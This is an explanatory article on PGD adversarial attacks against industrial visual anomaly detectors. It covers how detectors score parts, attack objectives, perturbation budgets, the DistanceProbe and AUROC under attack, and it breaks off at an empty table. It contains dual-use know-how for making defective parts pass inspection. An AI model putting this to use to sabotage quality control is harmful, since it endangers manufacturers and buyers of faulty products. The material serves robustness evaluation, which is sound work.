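# PGD attacks on visual anomaly detectors for industrial inspection

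## Inspection systems that learn only from good parts

A visual anomaly detector is an image model that finds faulty products by measuring how much a photograph of a part differs from photographs of good parts. In this field, good parts are called "normal" and faulty ones "defective". The detector gives each image an anomaly score, and the production line rejects any part whose score exceeds a threshold. On the most widely used test images, the best detectors now separate normal parts from defective ones almost without error. However, someone who knows the model can compute a change to the pixels that is too small to see but raises the score of a normal part or lowers the score of a defective one. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), builds up this change in many small steps.

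### Why the training set contains no defects

People traditionally did visual inspection. Cohen and Hoshen (2020) note in *Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences* that skilled inspectors are expensive, that their attention span can be as short as 20 minutes, and that different inspectors apply different standards. The obvious replacement is an ordinary classifier, but it has to learn from labelled pictures of both good and bad parts, and bad parts are scarce.

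*CFLOW-AD* (Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka, 2021) gives three reasons for training only on good parts: labels cost money, defects are rare enough that cameras seldom record them, and deciding what counts as a defect is subjective and takes expertise. Defects also range from thin scratches to missing components, so nobody can list them all in advance. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) notes that some projects have no defects to photograph when engineers design the system. Manufacturers may also be reluctant to share pictures of their defective parts. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, points out that a real production line can produce more than 20 types of defect, while most recent research datasets contain four or five.

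Images of normal parts are more plentiful than images of defects, so most industrial detectors use what Cohen and Hoshen named normal-only training. Engineers fit the model only on images of normal parts, and any large departure from them is treated as a defect. Other papers call this unsupervised, semi-supervised, one-class or cold-start training. Baitieva and colleagues reasonably object to "unsupervised", since choosing only good parts is already a form of labelling.

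### One image through a detector

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, is a common baseline. It shrinks each photograph, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a feature extractor, a network that turns pixels into vectors describing shapes and textures. The extractor is pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and PatchCore does not train it further. PatchCore takes vectors from the middle layers, because the deepest layers are too specialised in telling everyday objects apart and have lost much of the local detail. This gives a 28 by 28 grid of 784 vectors, each describing one small area of the image, or patch. PatchCore averages each vector with its neighbours so that small shifts in the part's position matter less.

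Before inspection starts, PatchCore runs the same procedure on every training image. For a product with 200 to 300 training images, this yields about 200,000 vectors, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). That is too many to search quickly, so PatchCore keeps only a subset, for example 1%. It builds the subset by repeatedly picking the vector farthest from those already picked. The resulting 2,000 or so vectors form the memory bank.

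For a new part, PatchCore measures the distance from each of the 784 patch vectors to its nearest neighbour in the bank. It bases the image's anomaly score on the largest of these distances, because a single bad patch is enough to make a part defective. The original method then raises the score somewhat if the matching vector in the bank is itself unusual. Implementations differ at this point. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection* averages the distances to the nine nearest vectors, whereas *Optimizing PatchCore for Few/many-shot Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses only the nearest one and reports a small improvement. Two detectors called PatchCore may therefore give an attacker slightly different targets.

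The last step compares the score with a threshold and accepts or rejects the part. Training does not set this threshold. A missed defect usually costs a manufacturer far more than a false alarm, which is a reason to set the threshold low, but doing so sends more good parts to be checked again. Because the choice varies from factory to factory, researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

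PatchCore can also put the 784 distances back in their places on the grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and smooth it to make a heat map of where the fault lies. This is called pixel-level scoring because each pixel gets its own score. The decision to accept or reject a part depends on the image-level score, which is a single number for the whole image.

### Reconstruction error

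Detectors differ mainly in how they get from an image to a score, and that route determines what an attacker has to change. The oldest deep-learning approach tries to redraw the image. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses the image x into a short code, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the image from the code. The anomaly score is the distance between the image and its rebuilt copy:

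A(x) = ‖D(E(x)) − x‖

An autoencoder trained only on normal parts should rebuild normal parts well and defects badly, but it can sometimes rebuild defects well too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *SimpleNet* that this can happen when a defect shares simple patterns, such as edges, with normal parts, or when the decoder is powerful enough to rebuild things that were not in its training data. The reconstruction error then stays low and the detector misses the defect.

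Diffusion models offer a newer version of the same idea. Such a model learns to remove random noise from images. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, mix the test image with Gaussian noise ε in proportions set by a number ᾱ between 0 and 1:

x′ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The network then estimates the noise, and subtracting this estimate gives a restored image in one step. If the amount of noise is right, it hides the defect but preserves the general shape of the part, and the network replaces the defect with normal-looking material. The restored image then differs from the original where the defect was. The score combines these differences at full, half, quarter and one-eighth size.

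### Distance to a memory bank

PatchCore belongs to a family of detectors that store examples and measure distances to them. SPADE, Cohen and Hoshen's earlier method, works in two stages. It first represents the whole test image as one vector and scores the image by its average squared distance to the 50 most similar normal images. It then locates the fault by measuring how far each pixel of the test image lies from its closest match among the local features of those 50 images.

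AnomalyDINO, from Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *AnomalyDINO*, replaces the older feature extractor with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that learned from a very large image collection without labels. DINOv2 cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one vector p for each. AnomalyDINO compares p with a stored vector m by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their length:

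d(p, m) = 1 − ⟨p, m⟩ / (‖p‖ ‖m‖)

The image-level score is the mean of the highest 1% of these patch distances. A 448 × 448 pixel image has 1,024 patches, so the score averages about ten distances. Damm and colleagues chose the mean so that a single outlying patch would not cause a good part to be rejected, which is a risk when the bank holds only a few reference images. With one reference image per product, the method still reached an AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec AD, the field's standard benchmark.

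If the pooling rule takes the maximum patch score, an attacker can raise a normal image's score by moving just one patch away from the bank, but to lower a defective image's score, the attacker must move every high-scoring patch closer to the bank.

### Density and feature modelling

A third approach fits a probability distribution to the features of normal parts and flags improbable features. In the simplest form, used by the earlier method PaDiM, each position in the image has its own Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The score of a feature vector z is its Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal parts vary little.

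Real features need not follow a Gaussian. A normalizing flow deals with this by training an invertible network that maps each feature vector z to a vector u which does. The probability of the original vector then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(z) = log p(u) + log |det J|

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to z, and the second term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around z. CFLOW-AD (Gudovskiy and colleagues) runs a separate flow at each of several image scales and gives each flow the position of the patch. It rescales the probabilities, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. The anomaly score at each pixel is the highest total in the map minus the total at that pixel. *FastFlow* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) processes the whole grid of features at once with convolutions, which preserves the spatial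 relation between neighbouring patches and makes the method faster.

CFA sits between the density models and the memory banks. Lee, Lee and Song (2022) argue in *CFA* that features learned from everyday photographs fit industrial images poorly, which can make defects appear more normal than they are. They train a small extra network that pulls the features of normal patches into tight spheres around stored centres and pushes them away from other nearby centres. CFA scores a patch by multiplying S, its distance to the nearest centre, by a certainty term, which is e^(−S) divided by the sum of e^(−D) over the K nearest centres, where D is the distance to each. A patch halfway between two centres therefore gets a lower score than its distance alone would give, so normal patches that fall in such a gap are less likely to be flagged as defects.

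All the memory-bank and density methods described here start with a feature extractor that someone else trained on general images. An attacker's change to the pixels can affect the score only through that extractor.

### Training with artificial defects

Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021) argued in *DRÆM* that detectors that learn only to reproduce normal images are not optimised for finding faults. Their own detector, usually written DRAEM, is therefore trained on artificial faults. It generates an irregular mask from random noise and fills that area of a normal image with a texture from an outside dataset. One network learns to restore the original image. A second network receives both the corrupted and restored images and marks the altered area. According to *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024), using both images is meant to stop the detector from merely memorising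 what the artificial defects look like.

Pasted textures do not closely resemble real faults. Liu and colleagues instead simulated faults by altering image features. Their model, SimpleNet, adds a little Gaussian noise to the feature vectors of normal patches and trains a small network, the discriminator, to tell the noisy vectors from the clean ones. During inspection, SimpleNet adds no noise. The discriminator scores each patch, and the highest patch score becomes the image score.

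Random noise points in no particular direction, so the network learns little from many of these artificial defects. GLASS, introduced in *A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024), moves each noisy vector along the gradient that makes the discriminator's task harder. It then projects the vector back into a shell around the normal one, neither too close nor too far, so that it resembles a faint defect. Like GLASS, a PGD attack alternates gradient steps and projections, but on the pixels of a test image. GLASS also pastes textures into images, much as DRAEM does.

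DRAEM, SimpleNet and GLASS still count as normal-only training, since no real defect enters the process.

### The benchmarks

Four public datasets recur in studies of these detectors. The totals for VisA, BTAD and MPDD come from Baitieva and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Product categories | Images | Where the defects come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 15 | 5,354 | Made in a laboratory |
| VisA | 12 | 10,821 | Made in a laboratory |
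| BTAD | 3 | 2,830 | Real production |
| MPDD | 6 | 1,346 | Real production |

MVTec AD covers ten kinds of object, such as screws and capsules, and five textures, such as leather and wood. Researchers normally fit a separate detector for each category. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) reports 3,629 training images, all normal, and a test set of 467 normal and 1,258 defective images. An average category has about 242 training images and only 31 normal test images, so results for a single category rest on a small sample. Nearly three quarters of the test images show defects, whereas most parts on a working production line are normal. *Optimizing PatchCore* reports more than 13,500 normal and 2,400 defective images across MVTec AD and VisA together, so VisA has a larger share of normal images, with at least 9,400 normal and about 1,150 defective.

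Clean AUROC (measured on unaltered test images) has risen quickly on MVTec AD. In Cohen and Hoshen's 2020 comparison, a plain autoencoder reached 75.4% at image level and SPADE reached 85.5%. PatchCore's reported score was up to 99.6% in 2021. The reported scores for FastFlow, CFA and SimpleNet were 99.4%, 99.5% and 99.6%. GLASS reached 99.9% in 2024.

Some of this success is specific to MVTec AD and how researchers test on it. Baitieva and colleagues found that many papers stop training when the test score peaks, or crop away the edges of images, where false alarms can occur. With a fixed training length and no cropping, they measured 90.3% for PatchCore on VisA, 95.5% on BTAD and 94.9% on MPDD. Despite its 90.3% on VisA, PatchCore passed only 56.3% of the good parts there when the threshold was set to let 2% of defective parts through.

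### Adversarial perturbations

All of these figures are for images that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong answer without changing the correct one. A scratched capsule, for example, is still scratched after the change, and a person comparing the two images would notice no difference. The attacker must keep the change within a limit, called a budget, such as the largest amount by which any pixel value may move. Against an anomaly detector, the perturbation can raise the score of a normal image, which causes a false alarm, or lower the score of a defective one, which lets a faulty part through.

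Researchers first found such perturbations in image classifiers. Goodge and colleagues extended them to autoencoder detectors in 2020 by hiding anomalies in industrial sensor data. In 2021, Lo and colleagues made anomalous images look normal and normal images look anomalous, using datasets that included MVTec AD pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Tests of modern industrial detectors began in 2024, when Cao and colleagues ran the same PGD attack against memory-bank and normalizing-flow models. Khan and Krawczyk (2025) later adapted that attack to AnomalyDINO-type detectors in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*.

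## Setting up a PGD attack on an anomaly score

Setting up a PGD test requires deciding what the attacker knows about the detector, which mistake they want it to make, and how much they may change the image. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of detector. When Cao and colleagues attacked CFA with PGD on MVTec AD, its average AUROC fell to 0.2% under one perturbation limit and to 43.9% under another.

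### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute how each pixel affects the score. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) also counts the training data, the training algorithm and its settings as white-box knowledge. For a memory-bank detector such as PatchCore, the attacker therefore has the stored vectors as well as the feature extractor. Few real attackers would have all of this, but testers assume it because they want to test the worst case. If a strong white-box attack fails, an attacker who knows less will probably fail too.

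Some attackers can only submit images and read the scores. They can estimate the gradient by slightly changing each pixel value in turn and measuring how the score changes. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values (three for each pixel), so one estimate takes 196,609 queries, including one for the original image, and PGD needs a new estimate at every step. Practical query attacks instead try random changes and keep those that help. Each query gives the attacker less information if the inspection system reveals only whether it accepted the part. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AUROC of its attack-resistant detector, COBRA, on MVTec AD fell from 89.1% to 83.4% under a black-box attack, which uses no gradients, and to 75.1% under white-box PGD.

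A transfer attack needs no access to the target. The attacker runs PGD on a substitute model, and the resulting image may also fool the target. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) that existing transfer attacks on image models often rely on information such an attacker shouldn't have, including the target's training data and the number of classes it distinguishes.

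Industrial detectors may be easier to imitate than most models because many use the same public feature extractors. A competitor could buy defect-free parts, photograph them and fill their own memory bank. The copy would be less exact if the competitor's camera and lighting differed from the factory's, so anyone reporting a transfer test should state whether the copy was built from the factory's images.

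### Which error the attacker wants

Cao and colleagues cover both kinds of error, missed defects and false alarms, with a single objective. They give each image x a label y, which is +1 for a normal part and −1 for a defective one, and maximise

L(x) = y · A(x)

where A(x) is the anomaly score. When y is +1, maximising L raises the score. When y is −1, it lowers the score. An attack that treats the whole test set this way is two-sided.

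The standard test therefore assumes an attacker who knows the true label of every part. Khan and Krawczyk list this label among the things their attacker can access. The assumption is strong, because the factory runs the detector to find out that label. It holds for a supplier who knows which of their own castings are cracked, but not for someone tampering with images of parts whose condition they don't know.

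An attacker who wants to cause only missed defects or only false alarms does not need labels. Lowering every score lets defective parts pass, and normal parts would have passed anyway. Raising every score causes many false alarms. A two-sided attack needs labels because it must lower the scores of defective parts and raise those of normal parts.

A common programming mistake is to use the dataset's labels directly as y, the sign that multiplies the anomaly score. Datasets usually mark defective images as 1 and normal images as 0, so a tester has to convert them with y = 1 − 2 × label. Without the conversion, the attack raises the scores of defective images and leaves normal images alone, because zero times the score has zero gradient, and the detector appears to improve under attack.

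### The two update rules

The attacker also needs a budget, written ε, and a norm to measure it in. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so one grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255.

At each step, PGD computes the gradient g of L at the current image xₙ. The gradient lists how fast L rises as each pixel value increases. With a step size α, the two rules are:

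l-infinity: xₙ₊₁ = P(xₙ + α · sign(g))

l2: xₙ₊₁ = P(xₙ + α · g / ‖g‖₂)

P stands for the projection, which brings the image back within the budget.

Each rule takes the best small step for its norm. A small change δ raises L by roughly the sum of each pixel value's change times its gradient. If each value may change by at most α, L rises most when every value moves the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small the gradient. If the total length of the step is limited to α instead, the best step points along the gradient, so the values with the largest gradients change most. With a gradient of (4, 3, 0), for example, the l-infinity step is (α, α, 0) and the l2 step is (0.8α, 0.6α, 0).

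Projection also depends on the norm. For l-infinity, PGD limits each pixel's change from its original value to ε in either direction. For l2, if the whole perturbation is longer than ε, PGD scales it down to length ε. For both norms, it then clips all values to the valid pixel range, 0 to 1. Clipping only moves values closer to the originals, so the image stays within the budget.

Anyone copying the update rule from a paper should check that it includes the projection P. Mirzaei and colleagues and *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) both state the limit on the perturbation but print the update without P. Taken literally, their formula would let the perturbation keep growing over the 1,000 steps both use.

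### A worked example with three pixels

Suppose a defective image has only three pixel values, x = (0.60, 0.10, 0.80), and the detector compares it with a single normal reference, (0.50, 0.20, 0.70). The score is the squared distance between them. Each value differs by 0.10, so the score is 3 × 0.01 = 0.030.

The attacker wants to lower this score, so y is −1. The gradient of the score is twice the difference, (0.2, −0.2, 0.2), and multiplying by y gives g = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2). The first and third values should fall and the second should rise. With an l-infinity budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02, the attack runs as follows:

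| Stage | Pixel values | Largest change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.60, 0.10, 0.80) | 0 | 0.0300 |
| After step 1 | (0.58, 0.12, 0.78) | 0.02 | 0.0192 |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.56, 0.14, 0.76) | 0.04 | 0.0108 |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.57, 0.13, 0.77) | 0.03 | 0.0147 |

Further steps change nothing, because the projection undoes them. The score has roughly halved.

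An l2 attack with the same numbers lowers the score less. Its first step has length 0.02, which moves each value by about 0.0115 and brings the score to 0.0235. The second step would bring the length to 0.04, so the projection scales it back to 0.03. Each value has then moved by about 0.0173, and the score is about 0.0205. The l-infinity attack did better because its budget limits each value separately, while the l2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation. Moving all three values by 0.03 gives a perturbation of length 0.03 × √3, or about 0.052.

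### Steps, starting points and which image to keep

The steps together have to be large enough to cross the allowed range. Khan and Krawczyk, for example, take 20 steps within an l-infinity budget of 8/255. This budget lets each pixel change by up to 8 grey levels in either direction, so the full range is 16 grey levels and each step has to be at least 0.8 of a grey level to cross it.

Steps that are too large can also make the attack overshoot the reference. Suppose the three-pixel attack had a budget of 0.20 and a step size of 0.15. The first step would move each value past the reference, leaving a difference of 0.05 and a score of 0.0075. The gradient would then point the other way, and the second step would return the image to its starting point, with a score of 0.030. The attack would therefore appear to have achieved nothing after any even number of steps.

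A careful tester records the score at every step and keeps the image with the highest value of L. This adds almost no computation, since PGD computes the scores anyway. Cao and colleagues' published procedure instead keeps the last image, which can make an attack look weaker than it was.

Their procedure also starts from the unaltered image, which can be a poor choice. If a normal image exactly matched the reference in the three-pixel example, every difference would be zero, and so would the gradient. PGD would never change the image, even though any change would raise the score. A random start solves this by adding a small random perturbation within the budget before the first step. It can also lead the attack to a better solution, so some testers repeat the attack from several starting points and keep the best result for each image.

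Mirzaei and colleagues use 10 random starts of 1,000 steps each. On the 1,725 test images of MVTec AD, this requires 17.25 million gradient computations, compared with 34,500 for one start of 20 steps. A tester can often avoid most of that computation by plotting the average score against the number of steps and stopping once the curve is flat. Detectors that add random noise during inspection take more computation to attack, because each gradient varies with the noise and the attacker has to average several.

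### Comparing budgets

The budget should be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. Cao and colleagues chose 2/255 for l-infinity and 0.2 for l2 to keep the changes imperceptible, while Khan and Krawczyk, like Nafez and colleagues, allow 8/255. The larger budget calls for some caution in inspection because a hairline scratch may differ from the surrounding metal by only a few grey levels. A change of eight levels could in principle erase the scratch or create a new one.

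Readers can't compare budgets in different norms directly. If an image has n values and each of them changes by ε, the perturbation has an l2 length of ε × √n. The length therefore depends on the size of the image:

| Colour image | Number of values | l2 length if every value changes by 2/255 | l2 length if every value changes by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3.04 | 12.2 |
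| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 3.48 | 13.9 |
| 448 × 448 | 602,112 | 6.09 | 24.3 |

Cao and colleagues resize their images to 256 by 256. At that size, their l2 budget of 0.2 is about 17 times smaller than the l2 norm of the largest perturbation their l-infinity budget allows. An attacker could use the l2 budget to change every value by about a ninth of a grey level, or to change about 2,600 values (1.3% of the total) by one whole level each. In general, an l2 budget of k/255 allows k² changes of one grey level, and 0.2 is 51/255. The smaller l2 budget explains much of the difference between CFA's two scores.

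An l2 attacker, unlike an l-infinity attacker, can concentrate the change in a few values. With a budget of 0.2, they could alter a single value by 51 grey levels. With a budget of 3.48, they could make every change that the 2/255 attacker can make, or turn 12 values from black to white. An l2 budget that matches the l-infinity budget in length therefore allows more changes, and might produce visible specks.

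Published l2 budgets are far below that level. Nafez et al. and Mirzaei et al. test budgets from 16/255 to about 128/255, or 0.06 to 0.5. Khan and Krawczyk use 64/255 and find that their defended detector loses much less accuracy than under l-infinity attacks. The small budget is a simpler explanation for this than the one they give. On their 448 by 448 images, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an l2 length of 24.3, which is 97 times their l2 budget. They argue that the l2 limit spreads the change over all pixels and prevents large changes to any one of them, but an l2 limit allows concentrated changes. Good results at such small l2 budgets are weak evidence of how a detector would cope with l2 attacks comparable in size to the l-infinity ones.

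Preprocessing can cause another error. Feature extractors usually expect normalised images, where each colour channel has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. For ImageNet, that standard deviation is about 0.225. If a tester applies a budget of 8/255 to the normalised values, the original pixel values change by less than two grey levels, and the effective budget is about 4.4 times smaller than reported. Khan and Krawczyk avoid this by dividing both the budget and the step size by each channel's standard deviation. Including the normalisation in the model and attacking the original pixel values has the same effect.

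### Rounding to whole grey levels

PGD can produce fractional grey levels, but an 8-bit image file stores only whole ones from 0 to 255. A test that passes the attack's output directly to the detector may therefore measure the effect of changes that such a file cannot store.

Rounding affects the two norms differently. If the original pixel values and the l-infinity budget are whole numbers of grey levels, rounding can't push a value outside the budget. With a budget of 2/255, each value ends up at one of five levels, from two below the original to two above. Sign steps tend to drive values to the edge of this range, so much of the perturbation usually survives rounding.

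Rounding to whole grey levels damages a small l2 perturbation more, because it removes any change of less than half a level. It would completely remove the evenly spread perturbation of length 0.2. A more concentrated one would partly survive, but rounding can also lengthen it, since a change of 0.6 of a level becomes a full level. The tester should measure the length again after rounding.

Many detectors shrink a photograph before processing it, and most tests perturb the smaller version. To find out whether an actual image file can fool the detector, the tester should treat the resizing as part of the model, perturb the full-size photograph, round its pixel values and then score the result. Attacked AUROC should be calculated from the scores of these rounded images.

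### Attacking the heat map

Detectors that show where a fault lies give an attacker a second target. For these, Nafez and colleagues give every pixel its own label, Y, which is +1 where the part is normal and −1 where it is defective. The attack tries to raise the map M in normal areas and lower it in defective ones. Since PGD needs a single number to maximise, a practical form of the objective is

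L(x) = Σ Y(i, j) · M(i, j)

where the sum runs over all positions (i, j) in the map. The labels have to go inside the sum, before the tester takes the gradient. Changing one image pixel affects the map over a wide area, so multiplying the finished gradient by that pixel's own label would give the wrong direction for many pixels near the edge of a defect.

The attacker now has to know the exact outline of the defect as well as whether there is one. How the patches are weighted also matters. According to Khan and Krawczyk, normal pixels make up 97 to 99% of the images in these benchmarks. If 20 of 1,024 patches are defective, a plain sum gives the normal patches about 50 times as much total weight as the defective ones, and the attack may do little to hide the defect. Averaging the two groups separately gives them equal weight.

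An attack that succeeds on the anomaly map can still fail to change the accept-or-reject decision. Suppose a capsule has a scratch and the image-level score is the average of its highest patch scores. The attack lowers the scores of the scratched patches, which helps hide the defect, but it also raises the scores of normal patches, which pushes the image-level score back up.

Nafez and colleagues argue that the two attacks coincide for PatchGuard, their attack-resistant detector, because it averages the five highest patch scores. This holds only for normal images, where both attacks raise every patch score. They also describe an alternative that lowers the scores of defective patches and leaves the normal ones alone, so that the map looks like that of a good part. This is the more natural attack on the accept-or-reject decision, though they consider it much less effective against localisation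 and report that PatchGuard withstands it.

Other attacks are designed for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. Nafez and colleagues adapted two of them, SegPGD and SEA, to work on patches. SegPGD first concentrates on the patches that the model still classifies correctly, then gradually gives more weight to the others. SEA runs attacks with several objectives and keeps the most damaging result. On MVTec AD, PatchGuard's localisation AUROC under either attack was within 2.5 percentage points of its value under ordinary PGD, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter less here than the choice of objective.

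### When the nearest neighbour changes

PGD relies on a gradient that changes smoothly as the image changes. The gradient of the distance to the nearest vector in a memory bank changes smoothly while the same vector remains the nearest, but it changes direction abruptly when another vector becomes the nearest.

A patch's nearest stored vector can change between steps, which mainly hampers attempts to raise the score. Suppose two stored vectors lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and a normal patch lies at 0.45. To raise the score, the attacker moves the patch away from its nearest neighbour, at 0. A step of 0.1 takes the patch to 0.55, where its nearest neighbour is the vector at 1, again 0.45 away. The next step takes it back to 0.45, so the patch moves back and forth while its score stays the same. In a real feature space with hundreds of dimensions, the patch could move off the line, away from both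 vectors, but the back-and-forth movement would still waste steps. Lowering a score is simpler, because the patch only has to approach the vector already closest to it.

The way a detector combines its distances can soften these jumps or add new ones. The PatchCore version in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* averages the distances to nine neighbours, so when one neighbour changes, only one of the nine terms in the gradient changes. But PatchCore scores an image by its highest-scoring patch, so the gradient comes from only one patch at a time. To hide a large defect, PGD has to lower that patch's score until another patch scores higher, then lower that one, and so on. An attacker can speed this up by lowering the average score of many patches instead.

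Researchers met the same problem earlier with nearest-neighbour classifiers. One attack in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* uses no gradients. It finds the closest stored example with a different label and shifts the image a fixed distance towards it. Another trains a kernel classifier on the same data as a smooth substitute and computes the perturbation on that. *AdvKnn* (2019) approximates the gradient of the nearest-neighbour model so that existing gradient attacks work on it.

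Cao and colleagues used PGD to bring SPADE's AUROC down to 0% in every MVTec AD category, and Nafez and colleagues reduced PatchCore's to 3.9%. Khan and Krawczyk's argument that the gradient of a memory-bank score is too noisy for standard attacks therefore seems too strong as a general claim. SPADE's average over 50 images should be smoother than the distance to a single vector, so how much trouble the jumps in the gradient cause probably depends on the scoring rule. A tester can find out by trying the direct attack first.

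### The DistanceProbe

Khan and Krawczyk propose the DistanceProbe, a small network that learns to predict the nearest-neighbour distance. The attack replaces the memory-bank search with this network, so the gradient can flow smoothly from the predicted distance back through the feature extractor to the pixels.

The probe is designed for detectors like AnomalyDINO, which have only one to eight reference images per product. The attacker runs 50 other normal images through the same feature extractor, DINOv2, which gives up to 1,024 patch vectors per image, each with 384 numbers. For each vector p, the attacker finds the true distance d to its nearest neighbour in the memory bank. The probe learns to predict d from p alone. It has three layers, with 384 units in each of the two hidden layers, and about 296,000 trainable weights. DINOv2's 22 million weights stay fixed.

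The probe predicts log(1 + d) instead of d, which Khan and Krawczyk say stabilises training when distances vary widely. The logarithm keeps distances in the same order but reduces large ones more than small ones (0.1 becomes 0.095, while 1 becomes 0.69). Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and true values.

To attack an image, PGD maximises

L̂(x) = (mean prediction over normal patches) − (mean prediction over defective patches)

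Khan and Krawczyk call this loss "mask-aware" because it uses the true outline of the defect to sort the patches into the two groups. Both groups have equal weight in the loss, however few patches are defective. On a normal image, only the first term applies.

Before using the probe, Khan and Krawczyk checked how well it ranked patches held out of training. The Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, exceeded 0.85 in every product category. This check is useful, but it doesn't test the probe's slopes, which PGD follows. Two functions can have nearly the same values and very different slopes. For example, x and x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, yet the slope of the second swings between −9 and 11. The probe was also trained only on normal patches. Khan and Krawczyk expect it to be accurate near unaltered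 normal patches, but the attack pushes patches away from that region, and defective patches may differ from the training data even before the attack.

Khan and Krawczyk got better evidence by scoring the perturbed images with the real memory bank. AUROC fell to between 21% and 34%, so the probe's gradients were clearly useful for attacking the detector. A stronger attack may still be possible, because the mask-aware loss raises the scores of normal patches in a defective image, and some of these patches may be among the ten or so that determine AnomalyDINO's image-level score. To target the accept-or-reject decision, a tester could instead maximise y times the average of the ten highest predictions, and use the real score to choose which image to keep.

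The probe also gives the attacker more data than the defender, who has at most eight reference images while the attacker trains on 50. Khan and Krawczyk consider this consistent with a white-box attack. An attacker who already has the memory bank and the feature extractor could probably also obtain 50 photographs of good parts.

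## Reading the AUROC of an attacked detector

Attacks often push AUROC far below 50%, which is about what a detector would get if it couldn't tell normal images from defective ones. When Cao and colleagues ran PGD with an l-infinity budget of 2/255 against five detectors on the toothbrush images of MVTec AD, the AUROC of all five fell to 0%. At 0%, a detector still separates the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong order, so every normal toothbrush gets a higher anomaly score than every defective one.

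### Counting pairs

AUROC is an average over every pair of one defective and one normal image. A pair counts as 1 if the defective image has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. *On Pixel-level Performance Assessment in Anomaly Detection* (Rafiei, Breckon and Iosifidis, 2023) lists 12 normal and 30 defective images in the toothbrush test set, which makes 360 pairs. SPADE's clean AUROC of 88.9% on this set means that it ranked 320 pairs correctly before the attack, and it ranked none correctly afterwards.

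Now suppose a test set has only four normal parts, with scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and four defective ones, with scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. All 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 100%. The factory has set its threshold at 0.275, between the two groups. An attacker then shifts the scores the wrong way:

| Attack | Normal scores | Defective scores | AUROC | Missed defects | False alarms |
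|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 100% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Both groups shifted by 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 50% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Both groups shifted by 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only defective scores lowered by 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 50% | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Only normal scores raised by 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 50% | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

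A shift of 0.10 on both sides leaves the two groups with the same four scores. The defective part at 0.20 ties with one normal part and scores higher than none, so it contributes ½. The other three contribute 1½, 2½ and 3½, for a total of 8 out of 16 pairs. A shift of 0.20 on both sides swaps the groups, so no pair is in the right order.

An attacker who lowers only the defective scores has to move each one by 0.20 to bring AUROC down to 50%, twice as far as in the two-sided attack. AUROC depends on the gap between the groups, and a two-sided attack narrows that gap by moving both. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) describes attacking both groups as effectively doubling the budget. With real detectors this is only approximate, because doubling the allowed pixel change need not double the shift in the score.

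### One-sided results

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured each side separately. They worked with small everyday photographs instead of factory parts, treating one dataset (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100) as normal and images from other datasets as outliers, which take the place of defects. The l-infinity budget was 8/255. Three of their results, given here as AUROC in per cent, show how much the two-sided figure can leave out:

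| Detector and normal dataset | Clean | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
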